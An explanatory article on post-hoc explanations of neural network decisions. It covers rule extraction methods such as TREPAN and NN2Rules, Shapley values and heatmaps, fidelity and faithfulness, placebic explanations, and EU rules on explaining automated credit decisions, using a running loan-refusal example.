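# Rule extraction, Shapley values and visualisation as explanations of neural network decisions

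## Explaining a network's decision after it is made

A post-hoc explanation of a neural network is an account of the network's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. It can be a set of if-then rules, a list of numbers called Shapley values, or a picture that marks the parts of an input the network responded to. People want these explanations because a network's output doesn't include reasons they can examine. For example, a credit model returns only a risk score for a bank customer, and a medical classifier gives a doctor only a label for a scan.

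### What a network is, and why its weights give no reason

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it. In the plainest kind, the feedforward network, the inputs pass through successive layers of small computing elements called units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ:

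output of the unit = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A popular choice of φ, the rectified linear unit, passes the sum on if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. The last layer outputs the prediction. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes the usual procedure for setting the weights. An algorithm compares the network's predictions with the true outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid, then carries the error backwards through the layers and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

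A bank might train a network on twenty facts about each applicant, with two inner layers of a hundred units and a single output. That network has 12,301 parameters (weights and constants), and the bank can print out all of them. But it is tiny compared with many other networks. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, a survey by Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), described networks with millions of parameters as "not uncommon".

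The printout would not help a refused applicant, partly because of its size and partly because no single number in it is the weight of income. Logistic regression, an older scoring method, gives each feature one weight, so a trained reader can see how much an extra thousand euros of income lowers the estimated risk. In the network, income feeds into a hundred units, and whether a given unit passes anything on also depends on the other nineteen inputs. The same small rise in income can therefore change a unit's output for one applicant but not for another, if the second applicant's sum for that unit is well below zero.

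Zednik (2019) adds in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that networks often learn internal representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual parameters. He also notes that developers are often the first to ask for an explanation, even though they usually have all the parameter values, so secrecy is not the main obstacle.

A network's output may be only one part of a decision. In Zednik's example, the network gives a loan applicant a risk value of 0.794, and an employee has to know that this is high before acting on it. The refusal comes from a person or a cut-off applied to the score. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that real systems also place business rules, black lists and white lists around the model. Post-hoc methods generally explain the score or class the network assigns, so if a black list caused the refusal,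 even a perfect explanation of the score would not give the reason for it.

Martens and colleagues also distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", two questions that applicants easily confuse. A network can predict defaults well from a feature that is merely correlated with financial trouble. An explanation that cites this feature is correct about the network, but the applicant learns little from it about her finances.

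Post-hoc explanation thus uses a second algorithm to explain the first. Martens and colleagues find some irony in using one complex system to remedy the complexity of another. Many of these methods only feed the network inputs and record its outputs, without examining its internals. A local explanation covers one decision, such as this refusal. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as how much yearly income counts across all the bank's applicants. Ras and colleagues observe that rules for one input and its neighbourhood match the network better than rules for every possible input, as one would expect, since they have less to cover. However, a local rule may not hold for another applicant.

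### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose score exceeds 0.6, and an applicant scores 0.794. (The figures in this example, apart from Zednik's score, are invented.)

The bank could give her a rule: IF net monthly income is below €2,500 AND the applicant has missed two or more payments in the past year, THEN refuse. Such a rule typically comes from a surrogate, a simpler model, such as a decision tree, built to imitate the network. It describes the conditions under which the network gives this output.

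The bank could instead show her a bar chart of Shapley values, which are named after Lloyd Shapley's scheme for dividing a payoff among the players of a game. The chart starts from a baseline, here the average score of 0.35 among past applicants. Missed payments add 0.25, low income adds 0.15, existing debts add 0.094, and nine years with the same employer subtract 0.05. The total is 0.794. This list is an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. Here, each number measures how far a feature moved her score from the baseline. The numbers depend on the choice of baseline and on the value function, the rule that defines the model's output when only some features are known.

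The applicant's file also holds a scanned payslip, which a second network checks for tampering and flags. A heatmap, which is also an attribution, colours each part of the scan according to how strongly the flag depended on it. Here the colour is concentrated on the line showing her net pay. Zednik points out that heatmaps help answer the "why" question only when the highlighted area resembles something a person can recognise. He cites an old story, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, about a network that seemed to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned the weather in the photographs. A heatmap would likely have highlighted the clouds. On the payslip, colour on a scanner smudge would similarly suggest that the network may have relied on something irrelevant. Even a sensible-looking heatmap is incomplete because, as Ras and colleagues note, attribution methods show which factors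 had a significant effect but not why those factors matter.

Feature visualisation is also a visual method, but it does not concern any particular payslip. It synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen unit of the network, to suggest what that unit responds to in general.

Rule extraction came first. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the earliest method to 1988 and describe a wave of papers in the 1990s, then a decline, possibly because interest in neural networks had fallen, and a recent revival. Ras and colleagues credit three works from 2009 to 2014 with making visualisation popular. Some heatmaps from that period were computed from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known method for computing Shapley values for a model's features. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in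 Law* (Górski, 2026) lists SHAP and the heatmap method Grad-CAM as still common choices for neural networks. Researchers now also explain language models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) covers highlighted input words, explanations in ordinary sentences, and chain-of-thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

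The developer of the credit network wants to know whether the model is broken. Ras and colleagues describe this as a need for information to diagnose, debug and repair a system. A heatmap that highlights a scanner smudge meets this need well, even if no customer ever sees it. An auditor may ask a similar question, such as Zednik's example of whether the risk model has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk.

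A domain expert who uses a model, such as a loan officer, must decide whether to follow a particular output. She knows lending but may not know statistics. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) argues that experts like her want explanations in terms of their own field and may not need insight into the technical workings. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The decision-makers then ask questions that the ranking does not answer: why one variable outranks another, whether a feasible intervention would change the prediction, and whether the data hold up in all conditions.

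The applicant wants to know why she was refused and what she could change, and she may know neither banking nor machine learning. As an example of an incoherent explanation, Martens and colleagues describe a case almost exactly like hers, in which a lay person refused credit is given SHAP output as the reason. People in her position may also want information from outside the model. *Information That Matters* (2024), an empirical study of AI novices who could be affected by algorithmic decisions, stresses information about the intention behind a system, which a bar chart of features does not show.

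European Union law gives people some right to an explanation of an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment of that February, describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that whoever is responsible for the data processing must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Merely communicating an algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

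That last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, for example "with a monthly income of €2,900 the bank would have approved the loan". None of the three explanations in the loan example fully provides one. The rule comes closest, but an applicant who earns €2,600 avoids only this rule and may still be rejected under another. The bar chart assigns 0.15 to her income but doesn't show what income would bring the score below 0.6. The heatmap shows which part of the payslip counted against her, but not what would need to change.

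The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive will apply from 20 November 2026. *Consumer credits* (2023), the European Parliament's summary of the directive, mentions a right to human intervention where the lender's assessment involves automated processing. Górski reads Article 18(8) as the directive's central rule on explanations for credit scoring. On his reading, the consumer must get a clear and comprehensible account of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. He doubts that SHAP and similar methods can satisfy this. He thinks their explanations are often too complex for the rationale to be clear and give the consumer nothing to act on, and that lenders should also have to provide a legal justification. His argument rests on legal analysis and experience of building such systems, so it does not establish how often consumers are left helpless.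 He does distinguish an account of what moved the score from a defence of the refusal as lawful and fair. A refused person might demand either, and even a fully accurate account of the score could reveal that the refusal has no such defence.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

People who receive an explanation need to know in what sense it is good, and the literature uses overlapping terms for this. The simplest measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the network. If a rule list and the network agree on 940 of 1,000 loan applications, the rule list's fidelity is 94%, whether or not the borrowers repay. A surrogate with perfect fidelity therefore repeats all of the network's mistakes. El Mekkaoui and colleagues distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which compares the rules with the true outcomes.

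Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the network's output. If the credit network relies on postcode, and income closely tracks postcode in the bank's region, a rule about income might reach the same 94% agreement while naming the wrong feature. Agreement could even reach 100% if income and postcode lined up perfectly in the test applications. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state the assumption behind inferring faithfulness from fidelity, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The postcode case shows how that assumption can fail. Martens and colleagues give a more direct example, in which an explanation cites "employment stability" although the credit model does not use it. An applicant who believed this explanation and took a steadier job would not improve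 their chances with the bank.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its recipient, whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right, either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with an invented system that classifies texts and colours the words that supposedly mattered. It colours random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users find the first kind of heatmap more convincing, rely on the output more in those cases, and so perform better, even though all the heatmaps misrepresent what drove the classification.

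An explanation is therefore not proven faithful by users approving of it or making better decisions with it. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because anyone able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending may wrongly believe that the attached reasons show how the model reached it. A loan officer could make the same mistake with a bar chart, though the stakes would be lower.

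Some papers call faithfulness "correctness", and Ras and colleagues apply "fidelity" to heatmaps as well as to rules. Fidelity can be measured by counting, but faithfulness has no direct measure, so researchers test it indirectly, for example by erasing the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that such tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, and it still treats the matter as open in 2026.

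Jacovi and Goldberg had argued six years earlier against judging faithfulness as a strict yes or no. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and somebody will always find an input on which the two disagree. They proposed degrees of faithfulness for a particular task or region of inputs, and asked when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. For the refused applicant, one fairly concrete test is whether her score falls below 0.6 if she applies again with the income the bank named and nothing else changed.

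## What makes a belief about a model justified

The bank's bar chart could lead the refused applicant to four beliefs, but it is not equally good evidence for each. She might believe that missed payments counted against her, that her score would fall if she paid off her debts, that the network penalises missed payments more than low income for every applicant, and that the bank was right to refuse her.

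The chart's figure of 0.25 for missed payments is relative to a baseline, and the network may treat missed payments differently at different incomes, so a clean record would not necessarily have lowered her score by 0.25. LIME comes closer to showing what would happen if an input changed. It alters one input in many ways, records the network's outputs and fits a weighted sum to them, counting the smallest alterations most. But as Fleisher (2022) explains in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, a feature that LIME treats as unimportant could still change the output if altered drastically. A local explanation also does not show how the network behaves in general. Zerilli (2022) warns in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that a generalisation that fits one decision may contradict the network's behaviour elsewhere.

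As Ras and colleagues note, knowing how a network reached an output is also different from accepting that output as right. Zerilli gives the example of a system that detects a correlation between asthma and recovery from pneumonia. A doctor who learns this knows what the prediction is based on, but she can't judge the recommendation until she also learns that hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively, which she won't find out by studying the model. Conversely, a long record of correct predictions is a reason to accept the next one, but it is no evidence about which inputs the network used.

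### Three conditions

An explanation can give someone a true belief about a model that they have no good reason to hold. The belief is justified only if the explanation would differ for a different model, the person draws only conclusions that the method supports, and they have some way to notice when the method fails.

Evidence has to vary with the thing it is evidence for. If a bank prints "low income, missed payments" on every refusal letter, nobody can learn anything about the network from the letter. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably take it as the reason for the correct label. Rudin adds that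 such maps could be identical even if the model were always wrong. But an explanation only has to change when the model changes in a way that would make the belief false, so the husky map may still justify a belief about which parts of the photograph the network ignores.

Even a method that responds to the model supports only some conclusions about it. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica had evidence of how the scores relate to race and treated it as evidence of how COMPAS computes them.

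Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the original model 90% of the time, and concludes that a loan officer who can't tell which one in ten explanations is wrong can't trust any of them. This seems too strict, since people reasonably act on sources that are right nine times out of ten. The more serious problem is that an officer who has no way to notice errors will go on believing the explanations after the bank retrains the network and the 90% drops to 60%. People rely on street maps without checking them first, but a wrong map soon leads them to a wrong street. An applicant who has been refused once gets no such feedback. The check can be fairly crude, such as changing the feature named in the explanation and running the application again.

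### Lucky, empty and second-hand explanations

The surrogate rule discussed earlier uses income, although the network uses postcode. If the network used income instead, the rule could be exactly the same, so the applicant's belief that income counted would be true only by luck. The bank could test applications that break the usual link between income and postcode, such as those of high earners in poor districts. If the surrogate still matched the network on these, the belief would have some support.

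A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information. The idea comes from an experiment in which Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed when she gave the placebic reason that she had to make copies. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations in a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imagined mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones (the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm") and ten saw fuller ones about calories and nutritional values.

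The median answer was higher in both explanation groups than in the group without explanations on all but one of the trust questions. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, while four out of ten did in each of the other groups. With so few participants, all of them with an IT background, these results are only a first indication. The app contained no working algorithm, so even the fuller explanations described a calculation that never took place.

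Later results are mixed. In an online experiment with 162 participants, *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) found that people reported more trust in an unreliable system when it gave potentially misleading explanations than when it gave only its prediction. They could hardly judge the answers for themselves. By contrast, when Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, fewer of those who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations followed the AI. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a study in which placebic explanations raised trust only if people thought a human had given them.

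Empty explanations therefore reassure some people in some settings, but how often they do so has no bearing on whether they justify anything. The diet app would have shown the same placebic sentence whatever its algorithm did, so any trust the sentence created had no basis in the algorithm.

Most recipients will never test a method themselves. Suppose the applicant believes her bar chart because a competent auditor has vouched for it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that patients often trust a diagnosis without knowing much about it or understanding it, and such trust can be reasonable. Relying on the auditor can likewise justify the applicant's belief, even if she doesn't understand the method, provided he has the right evidence. For example, he could train a version of the network without the missed-payments feature and check that the feature's bar disappears from the charts. He also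 has to tell her the method's limits, or she may read the chart as advice about what to change. Because she can't notice failures herself, he has to repeat the tests whenever the bank retrains the network, and she has to hear about any failure. If he tested only last year's network, she has little reason to believe this year's chart, however competent he is.

### The dispute over simplified explanations

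Every simplified explanation leaves something out or gets something wrong. Rudin thinks this disqualifies such explanations from high-stakes use. She recommends interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow the model's own calculation, such as a short list of rules. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that matched the network perfectly would do the network's job, and nobody would need the network.
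2. An explanation of a network that people do need must therefore be wrong about it somewhere.
3. Recipients can't tell where it is wrong, so they can't trust the explanation, or the network on the strength of it.
4. In high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model usually predicts about as well.

She concludes that developers should use the interpretable model. To support the claim about accuracy, she compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, with a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. The two predict rearrest with equal accuracy. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as loan applications. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too.

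The best reply to Rudin is that the step from imperfect to wrong works for a surrogate that is supposed to reproduce all of the network's outputs, but not for a statement about a single decision, such as "with a monthly income of €2,900, the score would have been below 0.6". The bank can run the network and confirm that this statement is exactly true, even though it doesn't replace the network. Sullivan reports that defenders of counterfactual explanations make this point, and answers that someone still has to select which counterfactuals to present, so a true one can distract from others that matter more. The reply to Rudin refutes the claim that explanations must be wrong, but it doesn't affect the practical recommendation. Where three rules predict as well as a network, a court gains little accuracy from the network and has the extra work of checking its explanations.

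Zerilli starts from how people judge each other's decisions. When a council bans tall buildings, residents assess the ban by the two or three considerations that weighed with most members, without examining the councillors' brains. Networks now fill roles that people used to hold, and he argues that the same standard should apply to them unless there is some special reason against it. An explanation must then be brief enough to grasp and let people predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance. In his view, that is often enough for someone who knows the field to assess whether a decision was justified, even if the explanation is incomplete and does not follow the network's calculation. He cites a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Once LIME had revealed this, people could dismiss the reason as spurious without studying the network's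 layers.

He allows exceptions. Engineers repairing a malfunction need more detail, and so may anyone faced with a correlation that existing knowledge can't explain. If many features contribute about equally, a list of them has to be long to predict well.

The weakest point in Zerilli's argument is the step from prediction to reasons. He holds that an explanation must cite factors that were actually operative, and he equates these with the factors from which one could reliably predict the same outcome. Rudin's discussion of race and rearrest shows that the two can differ, since a rule that cites race can predict the scores of a model that has no race input. Zerilli grants that this rule would be "in some measure misleading", but still considers it valuable because it would reflect a real social correlation. It would help a researcher who studies disparities between groups, but a defendant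 who relied on it in an appeal would be contesting an input that the model doesn't have.

Fleisher addresses a general version of Rudin's complaint, which he calls the rationalization objection. The objection is that explanation models compute a different function from the network and sometimes give different outputs, and that a model with both defects probably can't provide a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher accepts the two facts but rejects the inference, because successful scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, yet students who learn it gain some understanding of gases. A model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which lets biologists isolate the long-term benefit of sharing.

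Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and Fleisher argues that LIME uses them too. They keep the explanation simple, mark features as irrelevant by setting their influence to zero, and direct attention to the patterns that recipients care about. On his account, a person understands why the network refused a loan if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and she can use that information. He concedes that successful uses of current methods may be relatively rare, and LIME and SHAP often identify different features as most important. He also insists that some parts of an explanation be true. For example, if the bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, low income must have driven the decision.

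Sullivan replies that aiming at a good idealisation is different from achieving one. She gives the example of a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution by the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further, so it attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms. The gas law is also false, but harmless by comparison, because physicists can show that interactions between molecules hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature.

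She proposes similar checks for explanations, such as removing every feature that the explanation marks as irrelevant and seeing whether the network still reaches the same decision. In 2024 she knew of no experimental test that implemented this check. But other researchers had manipulated LIME and SHAP so that their explanations hid the most influential feature, which suggests that the two methods don't pass it reliably. She also points out that users of the gas law generally know where it is inaccurate, whereas many people given AI explanations know little about how machine learning works.

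Sullivan's reply is compatible with Fleisher's main claim that a literally false explanation can give understanding. But Fleisher's analogy with physics can't show that a particular bar chart gives understanding. For that, someone has to check the chart against the network, and the applicant has to know which of the chart's simplifications she can safely ignore.

### Trust, satisfaction and confidence

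Trust is an attitude towards the system, satisfaction is an attitude towards the explanation, and confidence is how sure people are of their own judgement. A person can have high levels of all three without any justified belief about the model. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue that it is useful to think of understanding in terms of certain human abilities, which implies that researchers should test it by giving people tasks. The table matches each concept to a suitable test.

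| Concept | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Belief about which inputs mattered here | People name the inputs; researchers alter those inputs and check whether the output changes |
| Belief about what a changed input would do | People predict the output after a stated change; researchers run the model |
| Belief about the model in general | Forward simulation on a wide range of new inputs |
| Belief that this decision is right | People accept or reject the output; researchers compare their choices with the true outcome |
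| Reliance | The share of outputs people follow, counted separately for right and wrong outputs |
| Trust | A questionnaire about the system |
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the explanation |
| Confidence | People rate how sure they are; researchers compare the ratings with accuracy |

Recent studies show that people's reported trust, satisfaction and confidence can diverge widely from their behaviour and performance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more followed its advice more often, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that people given actionable explanations scored significantly higher on puzzles than people given placebic ones, although the two groups did not differ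 significantly in satisfaction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once participants saw the AI's answer. Adding explanations did not raise accuracy further, even though participants had become more confident.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that participants valued the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but accepted no more of the AI's advice and were no more confident in their decisions. The study interprets this as shallow engagement, with the explanation serving as a cue for reassurance. That is possible, but the same result would appear if people had read the explanations carefully and found no reason to change their minds. Eye-tracking can't distinguish these two possibilities, though asking participants about the content of the explanations might.

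Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested texts in which a language model puts SHAP values into ordinary prose. The texts explained a decision-tree method's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, and language models stood in for the human readers. The texts did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. Lukassen and colleagues report that the texts raised the readers' confidence, and they use a placebic control to attribute the increase to the presence of text rather than its content. In the first experiment, however, the prose did not raise confidence significantly. Average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.81 out of 5 when the readers received SHAP values and accuracy statistics, and only to 3.92 with the prose. Results from simulated readers are at most a reason to run the same tests on people.

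A high score on a prediction task does not prove that an explanation justified anyone's beliefs. A loan officer may predict the network's decisions well simply because she knows lending. Researchers can allow for this with a comparison group that sees no explanation. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that sees a placebic explanation, which contains no real information, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given a reason at all. Researchers can also test the conditions for justification directly. They can alter the network and check whether the explanation changes, ask people which conclusions they draw from it, and include some explanations they know to be wrong to see whether anyone notices.

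## Extracting rules from a trained network

A rule is a statement that whenever an input meets a certain condition, the network's output has a certain property. The bank's rule about an income below €2,500 and two or more missed payments is an example. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes this as

φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

where x is the input, N(x) is the network's output, φ is the condition and ψ is the conclusion. On his definition, a rule applies to a network only if it holds for every possible input, so one applicant who meets the condition and still gets the loan refutes it. Most extraction methods settle for less and look for rules that hold for most inputs in a test set.

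A propositional rule compares single features with thresholds, as the example does. An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, for instance IF 2 × missed payments − 0.001 × income > 1, THEN refuse. With two missed payments, the result is refusal at an income of €2,500 but not at €4,000. The line between approval and refusal in a network often slants like this, and propositional rules can only approximate it with a staircase of small steps. A decision tree is also a set of rules, since each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is one rule, and the tests along the path are its conditions.

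In a 1995 survey, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle classified extraction methods by where they get their information, and most of the later reviews that El Mekkaoui and colleagues list still use this classification. Decompositional methods use the weights to derive rules for each unit, then chain these rules together to link the inputs to the output. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, feed it inputs and learn rules from the outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. For example, Extended C-Net, described in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020), trains a decision tree on the values of the last hidden layer, then uses the weights to translate the tree's tests into conditions on the inputs.

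A pedagogical method can be used with any model, but it provides evidence only about the inputs on which the model was run. Decompositional methods can in principle cover every input, because they use the network's weights, which determine its output for any input.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical method that produces a decision tree. Researchers still compare new methods with it.

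TREPAN begins by running all the training examples through the network and replacing their true outcomes with the network's outputs. If an applicant defaulted but the network would have approved her, TREPAN records "approve".

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm such as C4.5 splits the examples repeatedly by their features. Each split leaves fewer examples for the next, so the tests near the bottom of the tree are often based on only a few. TREPAN avoids this by creating new examples and running them through the network, which Craven and Shavlik call an oracle. In their experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split, although one of the data sets covered only 303 heart patients.

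The new cases TREPAN creates for a node must meet the conditions on the path to that node. If the path requires an income below €2,500 and two missed payments, TREPAN creates only applicants who meet both. It draws their remaining values at random from each feature's distribution in the training data. Because it draws each feature separately, it may create a 20-year-old who has spent thirty years with the same employer. The network will classify this applicant too, even though its training data contained no similar case.

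TREPAN extends the tree wherever it can gain the most fidelity. For each node n it computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 60% of applicants reach node A, where the agreement is 95%, and 10% reach node B, where it is only 60%. Node A scores 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and node B scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN splits node B first.

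The tests at the nodes have an unusual form, m-of-n, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions. An example is 2-of-{missed payments, low income, less than a year in the job}. The same test written with AND and OR is "(missed payments AND low income) OR (missed payments AND less than a year in the job) OR (low income AND less than a year in the job)". A 3-of-5 test would replace ten combinations of three conditions. To find a good test, TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's approvals from its refusals. It then tries adding a condition, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, and continues as long as the separation improves. This search is greedy, so it can miss a better test if the only way to reach it is through a worse one.

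TREPAN ends a branch in a leaf when it has created enough cases to show with high confidence that the network assigns nearly all of them to one class. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases share a class. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit chosen by the user, which was 15 internal nodes in their experiments. The limit keeps the tree readable but reduces its fidelity when the network is too complicated for a small tree.

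Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with one hidden layer of up to 40 units. The tasks were to detect heart disease, recognise promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognise DNA that codes for proteins, and identify the party of US Congress members from their votes. All figures come from test cases not used to train the networks.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
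|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On every task, TREPAN's tree, which imitated the network, was more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned directly from the data, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees also had fewer nodes, with 10 internal nodes for protein coding compared with 155 for C4.5. Node counts somewhat understate the size of TREPAN's trees, because one m-of-n test can contain many conditions, but its protein-coding tree also had far fewer conditions (36 against 155). On the other three tasks, its trees had somewhat more conditions than C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

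These results are thirty years old and concern very small networks. In later comparisons, no pedagogical method has clearly outperformed the rest. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, ran TREPAN and four other extractors on networks for 15 data sets and scored the rules on eight measures, including fidelity, length and overlap between rules. They found no method consistently better than the others.

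### Exact conversion

TREPAN doesn't use the network's weights, so it can't rule out that the tree and the network disagree on some input that hasn't been tested. Decompositional methods can, at least for networks built from rectified linear units. A unit is on when it receives a sum above zero and passes it on. As long as the same units stay on, the network's output is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs. The network is therefore a set of linear formulas, each covering one region of possible inputs, and a method that lists every formula and its region describes the network completely. Older decompositional methods could not use this property because they assumed that each unit's output is close to either fully on or fully off, whereas a rectified linear unit can output any positive number.

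Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, illustrate exact conversion with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). The network has two hidden units:

- Unit 1 adds 4 for red or 1 for yellow, then 1 for small or 2 for medium or big, and subtracts 5.
- Unit 2 adds 3 for red or 2 for yellow, then 2 for small or 3 for medium or big, and subtracts 5.

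Both are rectified linear units, and the network outputs "ripe" if their outputs add up to at least 1. A medium red tomato gives 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the network outputs "ripe". A small red tomato gives 0 for both units. A big yellow one gives −2 for the first unit, which becomes 0, and 0 for the second. Working through all the combinations gives one exact rule: IF the tomato is red AND medium or big, THEN ripe.

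The NN2Rules algorithm extracts rules from a trained network layer by layer. For each unit in the first layer, it lists the combinations of feature values that turn the unit on, and the unit's linear formula for those combinations. It then merges the lists to get the rules for the next layer, and so on up to the output. It accepts only features with a limited number of values, so a bank would have to sort incomes into bands first.

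Lal and Mithal applied NN2Rules to networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The complete rule lists agreed with the networks on every input, but some were very long. The table compares their lengths with the number of rules needed to memorise every distinct positive case in the training data. It also shows the effect of deleting all the rules that no training case met.

| Data set | Rules in the complete list | Distinct positive training cases | Rules after deletion | Fidelity after deletion |
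|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 1,793 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 344 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery | 280 | 6,663 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 182 | 414 | 163 | 94.5% |

The network for Adult Income predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year from nine facts about them, and its complete list is seven times as long as the memorised one. Part of this length arises because NN2Rules always considers the features in the same order, which breaks one natural rule into several narrower ones, so a shorter exact list may exist. Deleting the unused rules greatly shortened the Adult Income list and lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point. For the car data, deleting only 19 rules lowered fidelity by 5.5 points, because some test cases met conditions that no training case had met.

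Nguyen and colleagues developed another exact method, EC-DT, which builds a tree whose levels each test whether one hidden unit is on. They used networks with two hidden layers of five units, which allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of on and off. EC-DT removes the many combinations that no input can produce. On 20 tasks, it reached 100% fidelity with an average of between 10 and 282 rules, sometimes fewer than an ordinary decision tree needed. However, the individual rules are hard to understand, because they contained between 9 and 11 conditions on average, each an inequality over a weighted sum of the inputs. If a bank had twenty facts about each applicant, the reason for a single refusal could be eleven inequalities with up to twenty terms each.

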